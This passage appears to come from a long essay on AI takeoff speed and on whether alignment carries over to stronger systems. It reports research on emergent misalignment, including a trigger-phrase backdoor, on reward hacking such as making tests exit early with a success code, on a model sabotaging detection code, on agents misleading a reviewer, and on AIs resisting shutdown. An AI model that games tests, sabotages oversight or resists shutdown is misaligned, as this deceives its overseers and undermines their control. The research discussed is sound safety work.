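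Steady improvement could produce a burst like this. Mathematicians had already solved the problems they found easy enough, so nearly all the famous open ones had been too hard for even the best of them. An AI that improves at a constant rate will solve almost none of these until it is about as good as the best mathematicians, and then it will start solving many. Companies can also run a new model on thousands of problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI release in October with results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

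Yudkowsky's general point that smooth progress can have abrupt effects looks right here. But Christiano was also right to expect visible precursors, because AI was winning medals in school-level mathematics more than a year before it was settling famous conjectures. These figures don't show a single system improving smoothly while its results jumped, because Google's index covers Google's models, while OpenAI and Anthropic produced many of the best-known proofs.

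The implications for a takeover are less clear. Proofs are unusually easy to produce in bulk because they need no laboratory or factory. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, though he expected mathematicians to find some eventually. Worryingly, a count of solved problems would have stayed near zero for years while the underlying ability was rising. Anyone who judged the danger of AI by counting successful attacks could be misled in the same way.

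### Forecasters who tried to find their cruxes

None of this evidence shows whether beliefs about takeoff speed make people optimistic or pessimistic. The most direct attempt to find out was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results, and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

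They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

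At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had moved. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a very good explanation for the gap.

To find cruxes, the researchers looked for questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and scored them by how much the answers should change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. A question scores low if the answer that would change estimates most is one that almost nobody expects. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close the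 gap in risk estimates by only about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

The concerned group's top cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups. People would watch indicators like these to measure takeoff early, as in Christiano's world-output test. But if takeoff starts after 2030, we can't learn its speed from questions that resolve by then.

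The long-range forecasts make speed look much more important. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The typical sceptic therefore seems to expect centuries between AI outperforming humans at almost all cognitive work and AI displacing them as the main force, which fits Cotra's suspicion that many unworried people expect no real takeoff.

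The groups gave fairly similar chances that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. This suggests that much of their dispute is about when things go wrong. But these figures aren't directly comparable with forecasts of extinction alone, because severe harm here also included large falls in population or well-being. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

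The sample limits what we can conclude from this. The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly. Many in the concerned group were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or through the wider effective altruism community. Most importantly, the project mainly compared people who expect a takeoff this century with people who mostly don't, so the sceptics' views were very different from those of an optimist like Christiano, who does expect a takeoff.

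### Comparing arguments from a podcast

In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025, revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used a larger sample and didn't need people who disagreed to meet. They used language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

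They then compared the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. A pair counted as a real disagreement if one person could not consistently hold both conclusions, and 82% of the 9,182 pairs met this test. For those pairs, the models searched for the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

About 40% of the roots of disagreement were about causes, such as whether a cleverer AI would want more power. Another 26% were forecasts, 19% were about present or past facts, and 11% were about values. Forecasts stand out most, because they made up only 11% of the premises in these arguments. So the speakers mostly agreed that extinction would be bad, but disagreed about what AI will do and why.

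Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal arguments into five themes. Adding up their counts of arguments on both sides gives this ranking:

| Theme | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people can engineer AI's motives, alignment and control | 29 | 35 | 64 |
| How quickly decisive AI capability can emerge | 21 | 35 | 56 |
| Whether AI will protect or replace humanity | 20 | 16 | 36 |
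| Whether precaution is premature or overdue | 19 | 13 | 32 |
| Whether the danger is human misuse or AI acting by itself | 12 | 16 | 28 |

The takeoff theme ranks second, not far behind alignment, but it covers more than takeoff speed. In ten of its 21 optimistic arguments, the claim is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is mainly about timelines. Only about eight are clearly about whether progress will be sudden or runaway. The ranking is also based on how often people used an argument, not how much their conclusion depended on it.

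Speed seems to matter most in one disagreement that the study examines closely, between the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would let engineers add safeguards along the way. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. The models identified seven points of disagreement and traced four of them to a fifth, whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

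The models may have misclassified the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy as one about speed, when it is about whether control is possible. They contrasted LeCun's gradualism with Yampolskiy's premise that AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves and encounter malicious people, but all of that could happen slowly. Yampolskiy also compares permanent safety to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, a task that a gradual takeoff wouldn't make much easier.

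Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, so the models seem to have recorded the arguments accurately. The reviewers didn't check the later step of deciding which disagreements were roots, and the researchers matched the two sides' arguments into themes by hand. The podcast's host chose the guests, many of whom have no particular view on alignment.

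### People who changed their minds about takeoff

If beliefs about takeoff drive beliefs about risk, people who revise one should usually revise the other, but clear cases are hard to find. The best-known person to change his mind, the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, mainly revised his timelines. In 2023 he told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He became much more worried and left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

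In 2023 Sam Altman favoured a slow takeoff because he thought it was safer. In January 2025 he told the psychologist Adam Grant that a fast takeoff, over a few years instead of a decade, seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier. By his 2023 reasoning that made the outlook worse, but he doesn't seem to have become more pessimistic. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that takeoff had started and that living through it would probably feel manageable. His public tone is weak evidence of what he believes, because as the head of OpenAI he had commercial reasons to sound reassuring.

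Before Christiano revised his views, he explained in 2022 how an Olympiad gold would change them. He listed his timelines, his chance of a hard takeoff and his trust in Yudkowsky's forecasts, but didn't mention his estimate of the chance of doom.

AIs have spent years between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, which is evidence against the fast takeoff Yudkowsky expected. He hasn't given up on a fast takeoff, but the takeover story in his 2025 book with Soares doesn't need an intelligence explosion, and they were as sure as ever that it would end in human extinction.

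## Experiments on whether alignment carries over to stronger AI systems

Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism rests mainly on generalization, meaning how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations or higher levels of capability. They expect an AI's abilities to carry over but not its good behaviour, so their pessimism doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Other researchers expect both to carry over, and experiments can now test parts of this dispute.

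### The sharp left turn

In 2021 Yudkowsky told Shah that he expected an AI to stay competent on dangerous new tasks but stop deferring to people. Soares (2022) developed this idea in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicts that at some point an AI will generalize well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. He expects its alignment to be shallow and not to generalize with its abilities, and he calls this the "sharp left turn".

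His reason builds on what he said in the 2021 discussion with Shah. He thinks good thinking has a common core, so training on almost anything tends to make an AI more generally competent, but he sees nothing that pushes it equally strongly towards the goals its developers want. He also expects better reasoning to undo some of the good behaviour. For example, an AI trained to accept shutdown may work out that being shut down would interfere with nearly any goal it has.

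Soares's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and hunger and sexual desire evolved because they helped apes do so. When the apes' descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their purpose.

Soares imagines a fairly abrupt change, but his explanation of why alignment fails doesn't depend on speed. He says the change need not involve AI improving itself, since humans surpassed other animals without redesigning their own brains. If the same abilities took five years to emerge, their common core would still not determine the AI's goals. People would have more time to notice and solve the problem, but Soares expects AIs to score increasingly well on measures of alignment before the change, which would lead many people to think there was no problem.

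He is pessimistic because almost nobody is working on the hard parts of alignment, not because he thinks the problem is extraordinarily hard. He considers it a normal scientific problem of the kind people have solved before.

### The AI Optimists

In 2023 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published "AI is easy to control", an essay that puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Much of their case rests on gradient descent, the method that trains modern AI. It calculates how a small change to each of a model's billions of parameters would affect performance on the training examples, then adjusts them all to improve that performance. Developers can therefore change any part of a model directly, whereas parents can only reward or punish a child from the outside. Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning murder, gradient descent would tend to dismantle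 the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something that improves performance.

Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), objected that having access to the parameters is very different from understanding them. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, because gradient descent gives developers control even if they don't understand how the model works inside. Pope also argued that human values are easy for a model to learn and to use in its decisions. He therefore expects that, as models become more capable, an aligned one will come before one that could destroy civilization.

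Their other argument concerns inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Some pessimists argue that training will probably produce an AI that fakes good behaviour, because many more possible goals would lead an AI to fake it than to be good. Belrose and Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), because by the same logic neural networks should never learn anything general.

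Suppose a network has to answer yes or no to each of 1,024 possible inputs, and its training covers 500 of them. Then 2^524 rules fit the training data perfectly, and nearly all of them do about as well as a coin flip on the other 524 inputs. Real networks often do much better because training doesn't choose among the rules at random. This is a good answer to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that training favours honest AIs over fakers.

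Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against the analogy between evolution and AI development. He estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one per generation. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let humans pass on some of their learning, and even if only one part in 10,000 survived, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump in AI, because developers have no comparable loss of learning to eliminate.

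He also denies that condom use is an example of good behaviour failing to carry over. He argues that ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs in different environments than like one trained system moved to a new one. According to a summary of his *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to reward, whereas AIs' training data directly includes human values.

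The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, since it would let us ignore any case whose mechanism we understood and didn't find in AI. Pope seems right that evolution is weak evidence for a sudden jump. But human history shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that understand it without caring about it. Soares's argument about a common core could also be correct even if the analogy to evolution is poor.

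Pope accepts that takeoff could be fast, because AIs could take over AI research or gather their own training data. He expects it to be less abrupt than the rise of humans and mostly expects alignment to survive it. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and predicted no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings. He worries more about AIs choosing their own data, because he thinks a model's values come mostly from its data. So he and Soares disagree about what happens to alignment during a jump in capabilities, even when they agree that a jump is possible.

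The researcher Steven Byrnes writes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that he expects the most powerful future AIs to learn more like brains than like today's language models. A person can keep a desire secret for years without the brain overwriting it, so gradient descent's success with language models may be weak evidence about such systems. Byrnes would be pessimistic even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because some people wouldn't use it.

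### Knowing human values and caring about them

Language models turned out to be surprisingly good at moral questions, and people disagree about what that means for alignment. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that it undercuts an older MIRI argument that human values would be hard to specify. In a 2017 talk, for example, MIRI's Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI.

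OpenAI's GPT-4 usually does what people mean, and its ratings of how good or bad an outcome is are about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Barnett argues that developers could use such a model as a working measure of human values, which MIRI had expected to be hard to build.

MIRI's reply, as Barnett paraphrases it, is that everyone expected a superintelligence to know human values, and the problem was always getting it to care about them. Barnett agrees that MIRI never thought AIs would fail to understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He says MIRI used to think it was hard both to specify human values and to get an AI to pursue them, and that specifying them now looks much easier.

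Barnett seems right about the history. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such good language ability so early. But the evidence has little force against Soares's 2022 argument, because Soares predicted before GPT-4 came out that models would answer moral questions well, and warned people not to find this reassuring. An AI that can judge good behaviour is useful for training other AIs, but those AIs might learn to do what the judge approves of or to fool it.

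### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, tested how far the effects of a small change in training can spread. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. It said that AIs should enslave humans and offered dangerous advice.

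The apparent intention behind the code mattered. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write it without becoming broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. That model was misaligned when the phrase was present and seemed fine otherwise, so tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

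A pessimist can point out that a model's developers could cause this by accident and fail to notice. But the bad behaviour also spread in a way that makes sense to humans, as if the model had learned to play a villain, and an optimist can take some hope from that. If models group bad things together, they may group good things together too, and training on some kinds of good behaviour could improve the rest. Yudkowsky, a pessimist, wrote that he wouldn't have predicted the result, and for roughly this reason he called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far.

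In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that something similar can happen in realistic training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* is about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. One trick was to make the test program exit early with a code that signals success.

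When the model learned to cheat, it also became worse on all the researchers' measures of misalignment. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but stayed misaligned when working as an agent on longer tasks. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. Another remedy, "inoculation prompting", involved telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable. This reduced final misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model cheated more than 99% of the time. As with the security class, the model apparently no longer learned that it was an AI that does forbidden things.

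This is good evidence for iteration, because the researchers provoked a serious failure, learned something about its cause and found easy ways to reduce it. But the result of the ordinary safety training is a problem for optimists, because the model looked aligned in the conditions closest to its training and misbehaved in others. Another limitation is that the fixes worked on a model that did little to hide its misalignment.

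### AI agents that look for fixes

Christiano's hope that AIs will speed up alignment research becomes more plausible if they can do much of this work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared their results. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

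Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, and the agents' score on each was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so uneven progress across benchmarks lowered it. A method that achieved 40% on each of two benchmarks would score 40%, but one that achieved 80% on the first and nothing on the second would score zero.

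The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. This fits Anthropic's earlier finding that varied safety training works better, and suggests that how far alignment carries over depends partly on how developers train for it.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals, taking an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

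In a further test, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This resembles one step in the chain that MacAskill described, where each AI helps to align the next. But the capability gap between the two models was very small, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score.

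The agents sometimes cheated too. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it misled the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the winning methods came from cheating. The researchers noted that the agents weren't trying hard to evade detection and that more determined cheating might do more damage.

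These successes all depended on having something to measure. Research without a score is harder to judge. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which one in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test and found that two newer models scored near chance and that Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored below chance.

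With 92 pairs, random guessing would match the experts at least 55 times (60%) in about 4% of trials, so even the best result is only modest evidence of skill. The apparent decline in November could also be noise. Newer models are much better at mathematics and programming, but these results show no sign of a similar improvement. This supports Yudkowsky's worry about relying on AIs to solve alignment, though the human figure shows that experts often disagree about good safety research too.

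The difference between the two studies matters for takeoff. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when AIs work for days at a time, which would make experiments slow. They also warn that new failures have no benchmarks. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where researchers usually get quicker feedback. A faster takeoff would make that gap more dangerous, but the gap comes from the difficulty of measuring alignment.

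### Why no experiment reproduces the first critical try

All of these experiments used models that couldn't have taken over the world, whereas the first critical try involves an AI that can and may know it. Researchers can simulate a chance to seize power, but Soares expects a very capable AI to tell real opportunities from fake ones. The only fully realistic test would be to give a dangerous AI a real opportunity, and if the AI took it, the test would cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

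More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this. If an AI behaves well in 10,000 independent trials, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than about 0.03% of the time. That bound holds only for situations like the ones in the trials. Soares compares the problem to Newton's mechanics, which passed centuries of tests and still failed at very high energies.

Optimists can fairly complain that this makes pessimism hard to refute. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't present a theory that data could prove wrong. Soares had acknowledged in 2022 that his view has the "inconvenient property" that sceptics are likely to remain sceptical until it is too late. He said he might change his mind if AIs passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he didn't specify the thresholds and said only that he hoped to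 know them when he saw them. AI has since gone from school-level mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and his essay gives no way to decide whether that passes one of his thresholds.

Current experiments can still test weaker claims. Researchers can check whether a fix for one generation of models works on the next, as Pope suggested doing with pairs of alignment and capability techniques. If fixes keep working after large jumps in capability, it becomes less likely that they will all fail together later. If they keep failing, optimists should become much more worried, even if no single failure is catastrophic.

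### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic bases its official strategy on the view that the difficulty of alignment is unknown. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a range of scenarios. In optimistic ones, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a major scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can reliably control an AI much more capable than humans. Anthropic says it plans to find out which scenario we are in, improve safety methods if they can work, and raise the alarm if they can't.

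The plan has the same weakness as the experiments. Anthropic admits that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until AI becomes very powerful, and says it should therefore assume that it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it has enough evidence that it isn't.

Anthropic's own researchers read the evidence differently. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that current models are mostly quite well aligned. He thought that if alignment only required training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, it would be about as hard as inventing the steam engine. But he thought the hard parts, such as supervising AIs smarter than their overseers, were still to come, and that nobody had ruled out a problem as difficult as the Apollo programme. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported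 that in September 2026 he put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team before joining Anthropic, is more hopeful. His January 2026 essay is titled *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. He has long argued that people only need to align an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research, and can then hand over much of the remaining work of aligning a superintelligence. Such an AI would be much closer to the models researchers can already test, so results from those models matter more if his plan is right. Hubinger worries about what happens once the AIs doing that work are too capable for people to check.
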